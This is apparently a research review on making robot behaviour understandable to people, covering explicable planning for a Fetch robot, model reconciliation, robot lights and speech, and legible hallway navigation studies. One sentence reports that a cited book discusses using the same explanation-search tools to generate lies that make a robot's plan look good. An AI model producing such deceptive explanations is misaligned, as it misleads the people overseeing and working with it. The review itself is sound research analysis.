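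People may also attend to different features from those in the car's reward. Huang simulated observers who ignored either acceleration or turning, and the examples taught them much less. An exact observer could reject the true weights, because a detour that avoids sharp braking makes no sense to someone who doesn't care about braking. Observers who considered an extra feature learned just as well as before. Huang suspects that real participants overlooked acceleration, which is harder to notice in a video than from a car seat.

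How people learn may also depend on the task. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compared reward inference with imitation, in which people predict an agent's action from what it did in similar situations, without considering its reasons. In simulations, examples chosen for one kind of learner usually worked less well for the other. The researchers then showed examples to 147 people, who had to predict either movements on a grid or a simulated HIV treatment. People seemed to reason differently in different tasks, and examples that matched their way of reasoning sometimes helped.

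Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to explain their predictions about two robots on grids. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 wrote mostly about costs and rewards, and only two mostly about copying earlier examples. One person said they were "testing my theory of green's value". This is better evidence than the driving study that people infer a robot's rewards, but the grids displayed the relevant features as coloured shapes, and people's explanations may not describe how they actually chose.

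Narayan mainly asked whether it helps to show people a robot's mistaken path and have them correct it, as some mathematics teachers do with wrong answers. With 39 participants, she found no significant differences between this method, asking people to explain their own predictions, and ordinary tests. Thirty of the participants took a second test a day or so later. The groups that gave explanations improved slightly and the ordinary group got slightly worse, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

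A robot could also adapt its examples to what each person currently believes. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose examples that contradicted the behaviour people were likely to expect. This improved people's predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

### Policies with no consistent objective

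A car that learned to drive by trial and error may not behave optimally for any reward, so there may be no set of weights to convey. Its policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can check what the car would do in every state. In her thesis, Huang proposes showing people only the critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal:

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold

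Q is the expected total reward, as before, and the average covers all the actions. Suppose that on an empty road, the values of steering left, going straight and steering right are 9.8, 10 and 9.9. The best value is 0.1 above the average, so the state is not critical. If a car ahead stops and only steering left avoids it, the values might be 8, −50 and −50, and the best value is about 39 above the average.

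A person who sees these states can look for mistakes. If the car's critical states include pedestrians on crossings but none crossing elsewhere, the passenger knows to be ready to take over when someone steps into the road away from a crossing. But she has to notice that something is missing, which is difficult. In a test with 72 people and the video game Pong, a critical state with a wrong action significantly reduced trust, but missing or unnecessary critical states did not.

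Huang then trained two driving policies. One crashed about once every 700 steps, and the other, which had less training, about once every 640. Sixty people saw each policy's ten chosen critical states, its behaviour in random states, or a minute of its ordinary driving. Those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference.

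However, people who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy, so they put some extra trust in a car that failed in simple traffic. Participants only rated what they would do, so the study can't show whether they would step in at the right moment in a moving car.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) now treats critical states as a standard way to summarise a policy. The usual methods choose the same states for everyone. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) instead uses Bayesian inference to choose states and actions that add to what a particular person already believes, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' original method.

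### Showing what a robot cannot do

People also need to know what a robot can't do. If an arm grasps a cup that is too heavy for it and then stops, someone watching can't tell whether it is trying to lift the cup, waiting for permission or out of power. Huang used an optimiser to find a movement that would show more clearly what the robot is trying and failing to do. The hand stays on the cup, while the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the hand would have gone. The elbow rises if the cup is too heavy, and the whole robot moves towards a shelf that won't budge. The robot makes the movement quickly, returns at a moderate speed, and does this three times.

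She compared these attempts with a robot that repeated the failed action. She showed 120 people videos of one of five tasks. When they saw the attempts, 95% ranked the right goal first, compared with 60% when they saw repeated failures. Most of the gain came from pushing, where the failed action alone revealed little about the goal. With lifting, people already understood that a robot with its hand around a cup was trying to lift it.

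The reason for the failure was harder to convey. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average agreement with the correct reason rose from 2.9 to 3.7, but for the heavy cup it reached only 2.5. The method also covers only failures in which something stops the hand from moving, so it can't show that a robot has failed to see an object.

A robot can also report how often it succeeds. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) studied how non-experts interpret these rates for robot foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that people can ask to do almost any task. Non-experts interpreted the rates much as experts intend, but they also highly valued descriptions of how the robot fails. A success rate of nine in ten doesn't distinguish a robot that occasionally misses a vase from one that occasionally breaks it, though the two would be very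 different to live with.

### Judging whether a robot has improved

What people know about a robot can become out of date when it learns. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its moves. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections. The researchers warned participants that this could make the agent worse.

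Some participants were told only that the agent had changed. Others saw the old and new policies side by side, on the same grid as before, on a random one, or on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. The last option significantly improved people's ability to tell good updates from bad ones and partly corrected their tendency to assume that feedback always helps. As with the merging cars, people learned more from a situation where the two policies behaved differently.

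To find that grid, the system had to know how many points each ball was worth to the participant, which the researchers had fixed and told everyone. A household robot that is still learning its owner's preferences doesn't yet know how much its owner values each outcome. It could look for situations in which its old and new policies act differently, but it might pick a difference that its owner doesn't care about.

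## A robot whose plan surprises people, and what it can say

Someone asks a Fetch robot, which has wheels, one arm and a torso that moves up and down, to carry a block across a room. The robot picks up the block, folds its arm against its body, lowers its torso and then drives off. It has to fold its arm because it could tip over if it drove with the arm out. The person knows what the robot is trying to do but not about this risk, so folding the arm looks like a waste of time. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati use this example, with a photograph of a Fetch that fractured its head in an accident, to show what can happen when someone has a mistaken idea of a robot's actions.

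The observers in the earlier cases mostly didn't know the robot's goal, next step or priorities, but this person knows the goal and has mistaken beliefs about the robot. Exaggerated movement towards the destination wouldn't help her. Neither would a t-predictable plan, since its later steps can be easy to guess and still look senseless. The robot can instead choose a plan closer to what she expects, or correct her beliefs. Sometimes the owner of the room can also rearrange the room so that she expects a different plan.

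### Two models of the same robot

Planning software describes a robot by listing its actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. The robot's own model consists of this list, the starting situation and the goal. The person's model of the robot has the same parts, filled in with what she believes. In the Fetch example, the two models differ on two actions.

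| Action | Robot's own model | Person's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Grasps or releases the block | The same |
| Tuck | Folds the arm and lowers the torso | Folds the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | The same |
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Requires neither |

Suppose every action costs 1. The lowest-cost plan in the robot's model is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4. The lowest-cost plan in the person's model leaves out the tuck and costs 3. She therefore sees the tuck as unnecessary, although her plan is impossible in the robot's model.

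A plan is explicable if it is close to one the observer would expect from her model of the robot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* usually assumes that she expects plans that are optimal in that model. Predictable motion is a simple case, in which people and the planner share an idea of what an efficient path looks like. But people's expectations can differ even for a single reach, as the five different expectations of HERB showed. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) points out that for longer tasks there is often no common intuition to rely on, so the robot needs an explicit model of what people believe about it.

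### Acting as people expect

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, define the best plan as the one with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance to the expected plan

The cost comes from the robot's own model, which also rules out plans the robot can't execute. The distance depends on the person's model. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to bring its plan one unit closer to what she expects.

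In the Fetch example, α makes no difference, because every workable plan includes the tuck. But suppose the robot could also creep along with its arm out, at a cost of 5 instead of 1. If the person has no view about the robot's speed, she expects the creeping plan, so its distance is 0. That plan costs 7 in total. The plan with the tuck costs 4 and, if distance is the number of extra steps, has a distance of 1. The robot should therefore creep if α is more than 3.

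Counting extra steps misses differences in the order of steps. A car that changes lane and then signals takes the same four steps as a car that signals first (Kulkarni and colleagues split the lane change into three), but other drivers will find only the second plan sensible. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combine three measures of distance. The first is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, which is 0.25 for the Fetch. This measure ignores order, so it is zero for the two cars. The second makes the same comparison for pairs of steps in which one step makes the next possible. The third compares the situation after each step. If a situation consists of the car's position and whether its indicator is on, the two cars differ completely after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the distance is 0.75.

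To find out how much each measure matters to people, the researchers showed 20 licensed drivers simulations of a self-driving car and asked them to mark each of its actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the score from the three distances. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but this figure seems to come from the same ratings it was trained on, so it may be less accurate on new plans.

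The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the model of the person from the majority answers. All 20 said the car should signal before changing lanes. The drivers split almost evenly on two questions, which the researchers left out. A single model of "the person" can't represent such disagreements, and this would still be a problem if a language model answered in place of the drivers.

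Finding an explicable plan takes a long search because each new action can raise or lower the plan's score. For example, if a car turns into a parking space, parks and then signals, the late signal lowers the score of an otherwise sensible plan. The planner therefore keeps searching after it finds a first solution, up to a limit on cost, and saves any better plans it finds.

Ten people then rated plans for 13 new driving problems. In all 13, the explicable plan had a higher average score than the optimal plan it was compared with. In six of these problems, the explicable plan was also optimal, so the car only had to choose well among optimal plans, which a conventional planner treats as equivalent.

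Zhang and colleagues assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning each action to a task, such as collecting or storing something, and that an action looks inexplicable when it fits no task. Without explicitly modelling the person's beliefs, they trained a statistical model on labelled plans to predict which actions would fit a task, and scored each plan by the share that did.

To test this, the researchers had a robot build towers from blocks that looked identical, although some were heavier and took more effort to lift. The most efficient plan sometimes took extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, and viewers couldn't see why. Thirteen people watched videos of an explicable plan and the most efficient plan for each of eight towers. They could assign a task to 97% of the actions in the explicable plans and 78% of those in the most efficient plans. They rated the explicable plans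 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the most efficient plans 6.92 (p < 0.001). The researchers chose towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to confuse people, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

In separate tests with a simulated rover, plans that took the observer into account had 6.5% more steps on average than ordinary ones, although the paper gives the increase as about 10%.

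### When the person is right

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a real Fetch robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices. The most efficient plan put a cup and a device on the same tray, and the explicable plan made separate trips. Nine people rated plans for eight deliveries and preferred the explicable ones, all of which were less efficient.

But people who object to the shared tray worry that the drink will spill on the device, and Kulkarni and colleagues agree that it might. The robot's costs apparently left this risk out. If so, the surprising plan came from a fault in the robot's model, and the person's model was better. The formula counts every mismatch as a distance to reduce, so it doesn't show when the robot may be the one in error. Here it happened to produce the safer plan, but a robot that tried to change people's expectations instead would have done worse.

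### Rearranging the room

Sometimes no workable plan comes close to the one people expect. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant where customers expect a robot waiter to go between two tables. The robot can't, so it goes around them, and the customers wonder why. If the owner puts up barriers beside the tables, customers can see that the way is closed and will expect the longer route.

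Barriers cost money once, while the robot may surprise people every day. The planner therefore adds up the surprise over all the visits, the cost of the changes and the cost of the robot's plans, and looks for the set of changes with the lowest weighted total. It also allows for customers getting used to the robot. If each repetition has a fraction γ of the previous one's effect, the total surprise over T visits is

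surprise on the first visit × (1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose the first surprise counts as 20, the barriers count as 60 and γ is 0.9. The barriers aren't worth adding for a single visit, but they are for ten, because the surprise then adds up to about 130. The total surprise can't exceed 200, however long the robot works there. In the researchers' simulation, the planner added no barriers when the robot would serve a customer once, and two when it might do so ten times.

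A change that gives the robot extra work is less attractive in the long run, because the extra work doesn't diminish over time. In one simulated delivery problem, the planner made changes when the robot would work for a short time, but none when it would work for 50 time steps. As an extreme case, the researchers mention locking the robot in a cage, which would make its behaviour perfectly explicable but stop it from doing anything useful.

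They tested the method on three standard planning problems, without human participants. These are the results for a single time step.

| Planning problem | Change in surprise score | Change in the cost of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | −85% | +10% |
| Grid | −59% | 0% |
| Driver log | −29% | +8% |

The surprise score grows exponentially with the number of steps beyond the expected plan, so removing a single surprising step lowers it by 63%. The large percentages may therefore reflect a difference of only one or two steps. The paper also reports that the changes cut the total cost on the grid by 94%, but the starting figure seems to come from the ten-step test, and the correct reduction is about 59%.

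Some of these changes barely involved the room. In the grid problem, the person wrongly believed that the robot could move diagonally, and the researchers suggest that the "redesign" might be to tell her that it can't.

### The smallest useful correction

Model reconciliation keeps the robot's plan and corrects the person's beliefs until the plan makes sense to her. The planner lists every difference between the robot's model and hers, then tries correcting each one alone, then every pair, and so on. After each attempt, it finds the best plan in her corrected model. It stops when no plan in that model is better than the robot's, and the set of corrections that achieved this is the explanation.

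The Fetch example has three possible corrections:

- **A:** Moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** Moving requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The table shows what the person would expect after hearing each combination, if every action costs 1.

| Corrections | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Cost | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | No, the tuck looks wasteful |
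| A | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | Yes |
| B | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | No, it looks impossible |
| C | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | No, the tuck looks wasteful |
| A and B | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | No, it looks impossible |
| A and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | Yes, in a tie |
| A, B and C | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | Yes |

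The smallest explanation is therefore that moving requires a tucked arm. B is also true, but if the robot told the person only B, she would expect it to crouch. Since she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, she would think the robot's plan couldn't work.

A is enough for now, but if she later read in the manual that the torso must be down (B), she would expect both a tuck and a crouch, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. An explanation that no later correction can undo needs two facts here. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives B and C as an example, but this pair relies on the two actions costing the same. If tucking cost 2 and crouching cost 1, she would wonder why the robot hadn't just crouched. A and C would work whatever the two actions cost.

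Three differences give only eight combinations to check, but 20 give more than a million, and the planner may have to find the best plan for each. The book suggests a faster method, which checks whether the robot's plan would work in the corrected model, whether it has become better there or the person's own plan has failed, and whether each step of the robot's plan contributes something. This method can't guarantee that the plan will look best. If the person asks about one alternative, such as driving off at once, the robot can show only that its plan is at least as good as that one.

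This method assumes that the person can work out the best plan from correct facts. That is easy with four steps, but in a long task she might accept every correction and still not see why the plan is good. The method also assumes that the robot's model is true. A robot using it to defend the shared tray would "correct" people who were right to worry about spills. The search accepts only corrections that agree with the robot's model. Without that restriction, it could also find false statements that make the plan look good, and the book discusses how to generate lies with the same tools.

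The book describes two kinds of user study. In one, participants judged whether a simulated robot's route through a building was valid and as short as possible, and could ask for facts missing from their floor plan. Most judged correctly and found the explanations useful. In the other, participants had to explain a plan to a partner whose map might be different. When the researchers asked them to reveal as little as possible, most of their explanations matched the smallest complete one. The book gives no percentages. The explanations in both studies were about maps, which may be easier to understand than facts about how a robot's body works.

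### Explaining once or behaving as expected every time

The Fetch in the earlier example can creep along with its arm out, which adds a penalty of 3 per trip compared with tucking the arm. Suppose an explanation has a penalty of 10, counting both its time and the interruption to the person's work. Creeping then has the lower total penalty for up to three trips, and explaining has the lower total from the fourth trip onwards.

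This assumes the same person is watching and remembers what she heard. If a new visitor walks in before every trip, the robot would have to speak each time, adding 10 to save 3. If the penalty for surprising someone is less than 3 per trip, tucking the arm and saying nothing is better than creeping.

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that explanations add to people's mental load, especially in an emergency or when they have several corrections to take in. Sometimes the robot can't communicate at all. In those cases the researchers favour having the robot behave as people expect, provided it can come close enough to doing so.

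Persiani gives an example that supports having the robot send a message. A self-driving car is taking a passenger to his office when it detects a traffic jam and turns off the main road. The passenger would expect it to drive into the jam. The car could compare its new route with the one he expects and tell him about the change before it turns. He would then have no reason to wonder where it was going.

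### Lights, gestures and speech

A robot can send such a message with lights, sounds, gestures or words. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on a wheeled robot. One version used only a strip of coloured lights, and the other added a small humanoid robot on top that could speak, turn its head and gesture. The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and the real robot to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich.

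After each message, people chose its meaning from a list. The table shows how many chose the answer that the researchers counted as correct.

| Message | Lights alone | Speech, gaze and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Internal error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked by an obstacle | 77% | 54% |

The light signal for a turn was a moving yellow light, modelled on a car's indicator. It did poorly even though people only had to recognise that the robot was going to turn, not which way. Red lights, which signalled errors, did much better, presumably because people already associate red with faults. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are as effective as the humanoid for signalling errors, but the humanoid did significantly better in their results, 91% to 77%.

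Lights apparently worked best when the path was blocked, but this result depends on the scoring. The humanoid pointed at the obstacle, said that the way was blocked and asked people to clear it. The list of answers had no option for a request to move something, and the researchers counted "an error occurred" as correct. Someone who answered that the robot was trying to get attention may still have understood the request. The red light was almost the same as the signal for an internal error, so it could show that something was wrong, but not what was wrong or how to help.

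Without speech, only 28% of people interpreted the humanoid's gestures at the obstacle as an error. This suggests speech contributed a lot, though the study didn't test speech, gaze and gesture separately for the other messages.

People chose the right answer 35% of the time in the museum, compared with 65% online. The drop was larger for the lights. Different people took part in each setting, and the museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, some from poor angles. Conditions in the museum were still better than in most workplaces, because the researchers had screened off the area and a sound marked the beginning and end of each message. Someone busy with their own work might not notice a light.

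### Choosing words the listener will understand

Words can also be ambiguous. A robot that is assembling furniture and can't reach a part might ask someone to pass "the white leg" when there are two. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, had the robot predict how a listener would interpret each possible request before it spoke. It then chose the words with the highest value of

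P(listener takes the needed action | words, scene)

This resembles legible motion, except that the robot chooses sentences instead of paths. The listener model, called a Generalized Grounding Graph, links phrases to objects, places and actions. It was designed for understanding instructions, but Tellex and colleagues ran it in reverse to generate sentences.

Suppose there are three table legs: a white one beside the listener, a white one across the room and a black one. The robot needs the white leg beside her. If it just says "Help me", she has only a one-in-three chance of picking the right leg, even if she guesses that it wants one. "Hand me the white leg" raises the chance to one in two. "Hand me the white leg near you" identifies the leg exactly. Knepper, Tellex and colleagues use a very similar request as an example in a shorter paper on the same approach.

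*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes how the 2014 study compared versions of the system. The simplest used a fixed request and ignored the scene. Another chose words that fitted the needed action but had no model of the listener, so it could produce "the white leg", an accurate description. The full version also predicted how the listener would interpret the phrase, so it chose the longer request. Tellex and colleagues found that people helped more effectively with the full version than with fixed requests, and in a user study with a furniture-assembly robot they helped faster and more accurately.

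The best wording depends on what the listener knows. If she can't see the second white leg, the shorter request is enough. If she has just walked across the room, "near you" describes the wrong leg. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* notes that earlier work doesn't show how people with different knowledge of the scene, or of the robot's interface, respond to the same request. It also cites a study in which the style of a robot's request, whether verbal, emotional or playful, affected how willing people were to help.

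### Words compared with movements

A robot's movement can show clearly where it is going, but not why it can't do something. People who watched Huang's robot strain at a heavy cup were unsure what was stopping it, which the robot could have explained in a sentence. Similarly, the Fetch would fall over with its arm out, but it couldn't show this through any ordinary movement short of falling.

Unlike a light or a gesture, speech can reach someone who is looking the other way. But it interrupts everyone within earshot, and noise can drown out the important part. Suppose a passing trolley drowns out the words "near you" one time in five. The listener then has to guess between the two white legs, and her chance of picking the right one falls from 100% to 90%. If the robot also points at the leg, she can still get it right by looking up. The humanoid in Schreiter and colleagues' study combined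 signals in this way.

Speech also takes time. The request to clear the obstacle had 20 words, which would take about eight seconds at 150 words a minute. A robot that has already stopped can take that long, but someone about to cross its path needs a warning as short as "Turning left" or has to read the movement itself. Facts about the robot's body are less urgent, so the Fetch could explain, before it sets off for the first time, that it has to tuck its arm.

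## A robot passing a person in a hallway

Two people who meet head-on in a hallway sometimes step to the same side, then both step to the other. Each can see that the other is heading for the far end, but not which side the other plans to pass on. A person who meets a robot has the same problem with fewer clues, because most robots have no gaze to follow. She is walking towards it, so she has only a few seconds to decide, and she may be looking at her phone.

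*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared robots that signal their destination with robots that signal which side they will pass on, then repeated part of the test with distracted people. *Social Momentum* (2018), an earlier framework that Mavrogiannis helped develop, was already designed to convey how a robot will avoid people instead of where it is going. Much other work on legible navigation had still focused on conveying the destination, as one would for a robot arm reaching for a bottle.

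### Why the destination is not enough

Suppose a robot leaves one end of a 5-metre corridor and rolls a metre straight towards the other end. If it is going to the far end, it has wasted no distance. If it were going back to where it started, it would have wasted 2 metres, one out and one back. A pedestrian can therefore be nearly sure that it is going to the far end, and a swerve would lengthen the path without making her any surer. The straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible, because it is efficient for the far end and inefficient for the other destination.

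That metre doesn't show which side the robot will pass on. We can represent the two sides as targets, one half a metre to the right of the far end and the other half a metre to the left. A robot in the middle of the corridor is equally far from both, so the pedestrian's belief stays at 50%. If it drifts 30 cm to the right during the first metre, the left-hand target becomes 7 cm further away than the right-hand one. This gives her weak evidence about what she needs to know, which is the side the robot will take.

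### A parameter for inattention

Goyal and colleagues model the pedestrian's belief with noisy rationality:

P(intent | motion) = exp(−cost for that intent ÷ λ) ÷ Σ exp(−cost for each possible intent ÷ λ)

The parameter λ represents how inattentive the observer is. Mathematically it equals 1 ÷ β, but β described how efficient she expects the robot to be. If two possible intents have costs that differ by Δ, her belief in the lower-cost one is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ ÷ λ)).

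The table applies this to the corridor example, with wasted distance in metres as the cost. The values of λ are invented.

| Inattention, λ | Belief in the far end after 1 m straight ahead (Δ = 2) | Belief in the right-hand side after a 30 cm drift (Δ = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Over 99% | 82% |
| 0.2 | Over 99% | 59% |
| 1 | 88% | 52% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |

As λ rises, both beliefs move towards one half, but the belief about the side approaches it much sooner. At λ = 1, the pedestrian is fairly sure where the robot is going but has almost no idea which side it will pass her on. If λ doubles, the robot has to double the difference in cost to keep her equally confident, so the model implies that a robot should swing wider for someone who is distracted.

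The model represents distraction only as uncertainty. It doesn't account for a distracted person who misses the robot's movement altogether or keeps to her usual side out of habit. Goyal and colleagues leave it to future work to have the robot estimate λ and adapt to it.

### Replanning twenty times a second

A reaching arm can plan its whole path in advance, but a robot in a hallway has to respond to what the person does. Goyal and colleagues use model predictive control. Twenty times a second, the controller samples 250 possible movements over the next 3 seconds, predicts where each would lead if the person kept walking at her current velocity, and uses the costs to choose what to do next. Then it starts again. The cost is

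total cost = a × functional cost + b × legibility cost

The functional cost covers safety, progress towards the destination and avoiding obstacles. The legibility cost is −w × P(true intent | motion), so it falls as the pedestrian's modelled belief in the true intent rises. The weight w shrinks over the 3 seconds, so early signals count more, as they do in the arm's legibility score. There is no cap on exaggeration here. Somebody has to tune the coefficients a and b, which set the balance between the two costs.

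The researchers built five versions:

- No legibility: the robot uses the functional cost alone.
- Destination: the possible intents are the two ends of the hallway.
- Fixed side: the possible intents are a target to the left and one to the right, and the robot signals a side picked at random before each trial.
- Adaptive side: the targets are the same, but the robot infers which side the person is likely to take and signals the other one.
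- Social Momentum: the robot gets a reward for increasing the angular momentum of the pair, which measures how strongly the two are moving round each other. Its sign gives the passing side, so the robot reinforces whichever side is already emerging.

They tuned each version separately, so differences in tuning may account for some of the differences in the results.

### Forty-five people and five controllers

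The hallway was 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, with room dividers for walls. Forty-five people, mostly young and recruited at a university, walked back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot always travelled in the opposite direction. Each person made six crossings with each controller.

People changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side controllers than with the other two, as measured by their average acceleration. Average acceleration was highest with the destination controller. The study's other measure of smoothness, how much people turned along the way, did not differ significantly between controllers.

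In the table, competence and discomfort are on scales from 1 to 9, where higher competence and lower discomfort are better. The last two columns come from an analysis the researchers added after seeing the other results. Settling time is how long before their closest approach the robot and the person got on course, and stayed on course, to pass with their centres at least 80 cm apart.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Settling time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
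|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated Social Momentum and the adaptive side significantly more competent than the other three, and found them less mentally and physically demanding than the destination controller. At the average walking speed, a settling time of 1.63 seconds means the robot and the person had settled how to pass each other while still more than 2 metres apart. Without legibility, they were about 40 cm apart, measured along the hallway, when they settled it.

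The destination controller did less of the avoiding than the controller with no legibility cost. Its legibility cost rewards the robot for heading straight to the end of the hallway, which probably discouraged it from moving aside. One participant said the robot "took the same path I was moving".

People moved more smoothly and settled almost a second earlier with the fixed side than with no legibility, yet they rated the two equally competent. Some complained that the fixed-side robot didn't adapt to how they walked. Even when a robot clearly signals which side it will take, it can annoy people by taking the side they wanted.

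On the question about legibility, people also reported no significant difference in how quickly they could tell "where the robot wants to go". The wording may explain this. The robot was always going to the other end of the hallway, so someone who took the question literally had no reason to rate the controllers differently.

### Did people understand the robot, or did it just move over?

Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer settling time as a sign that people worked out sooner which side to pass on. But the measure depends on the predicted gap between the robot and the person, and the robot can widen that gap by itself, even if the person hasn't worked out the side.

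This matters most for Social Momentum. For two bodies of equal mass, the angular momentum about their midpoint is proportional to the predicted gap multiplied by their relative speed. The controller therefore rewards the robot for increasing almost exactly the quantity that settling time is based on, which partly explains why it ranks first on that measure. The destination controller averaged 0.08 seconds, so in many encounters the pair probably never had 80 cm between them. If so, the measure reflects how much room they had as well as how early they settled.

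*Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) provides a way to calculate the robot's share of the avoidance. It measures conflict by how far the predicted gap between the robot and the person falls short of the space they need, then calculates how much of each reduction in conflict would have happened if one of them had kept the same velocity. Suppose they need 1 metre and are heading straight for each other. If the robot's turn widens the predicted gap to 20 cm and the person's sidestep widens it to 1 metre, the robot's share is 20%.

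When Probst and colleagues simulated two identical agents meeting head-on, each had a share of 50%. In the first hallway study, the robot's average share never exceeded 23%. Its low speed may partly explain this, since a slow robot can do less to change the gap. The robot's top speed was 0.33 m/s, while people walked at about 1.1 m/s.

A higher share isn't always better. Probst and colleagues describe a simulated robot that comes up behind a slower walker. If the robot goes around her, the walker's share is zero, which is fine because she can't see it coming. If she has to jump out of its way, her share is 100%, which they call completely unacceptable. Nobody has established what share a slow robot should take in a hallway.

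The lower acceleration is better evidence that the passing-side controllers helped people, because none of the controllers rewards it directly. However, people would also walk more smoothly past a robot that simply got out of the way. Signalling a side made the encounters in the study go better, but the results can't establish how much of the improvement came from people reading the signal.

### Walking while distracted

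In the second study, 45 new participants did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used three of the controllers: no legibility, adaptive side and Social Momentum.

| Controller | Settling time, undistracted | Settling time, distracted | Robot's share, undistracted | Robot's share, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
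| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% | 24% |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% | 23% |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% | 20% |

Distracted people still settled significantly earlier with both legible controllers than with no legibility. Their acceleration was significantly lower with Social Momentum than with no legibility, but their acceleration with the adaptive-side controller did not differ significantly from either.

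Participants no longer rated the controllers differently. The researchers suggest that distracted people respond to a robot's movement without forming much of an opinion about it. The participants may also have had little attention left for judging the robot, since their ratings varied less overall.

The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit. The gap in acceleration between Social Momentum and no legibility looked wider among faster walkers, especially distracted ones, but this three-way interaction was not statistically significant.

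The "undistracted" figures come from the first study's participants. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, and the first group did five trials instead of three, so differences between the groups could have causes other than distraction. The distraction was also fairly mild. The recording ran at a slow 90 words a minute, and 91% of the participants answered every question correctly. The researchers acknowledge that people may have felt safe ignoring such a slow robot.

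Legible motion only helps if the person notices it, but a robot can instead plan for someone who won't. Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, cite observational studies in which 12% to 45% of pedestrians were distracted. Their robotic wheelchair detected texting from a person's posture and kept a margin of 0.5 metres around the predicted path of anyone texting, compared with 0.3 metres for other pedestrians.

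Twelve people compared this version with one that kept a 0.5-metre margin for everybody and one that made no predictions. Predicting people's paths made the robot's motion much smoother but didn't significantly improve the ratings. Adding the posture detector left the motion about as smooth and raised the rating for smoothness from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 7. Tadano and colleagues conclude that people value the robot's response to their attention. However, the versions with and without the detector gave a texting pedestrian the same margin, so extra room for distracted people can't explain the higher rating.

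The timing of the robot's signals may also matter. In *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation* (Taylor, 2024), 32 people watched a robot move between six goals, with and without a distracting task. When the robot first had to cross an area where its goal was bound to be ambiguous, people were confident of the goal for longer if the robot signalled later in the path, whether or not they were distracted. A controller that always favours early signals could therefore waste effort on signals that people can't yet interpret.

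### Keeping to the customary side

In many places, people expect each other to keep to one side of a corridor. A robot that follows this custom may seem easy to read simply because it does what everybody does.

In the first hallway study, the person and robot passed each other on the customary side in 69% of encounters. The rate was 81% with the destination controller and 76% with no legibility, because those robots signalled no side and left the choice to the person. It was about 50% with the fixed side, which was chosen at random. People still settled sooner and moved more smoothly with the fixed side than with the other two, so custom can't explain that advantage.

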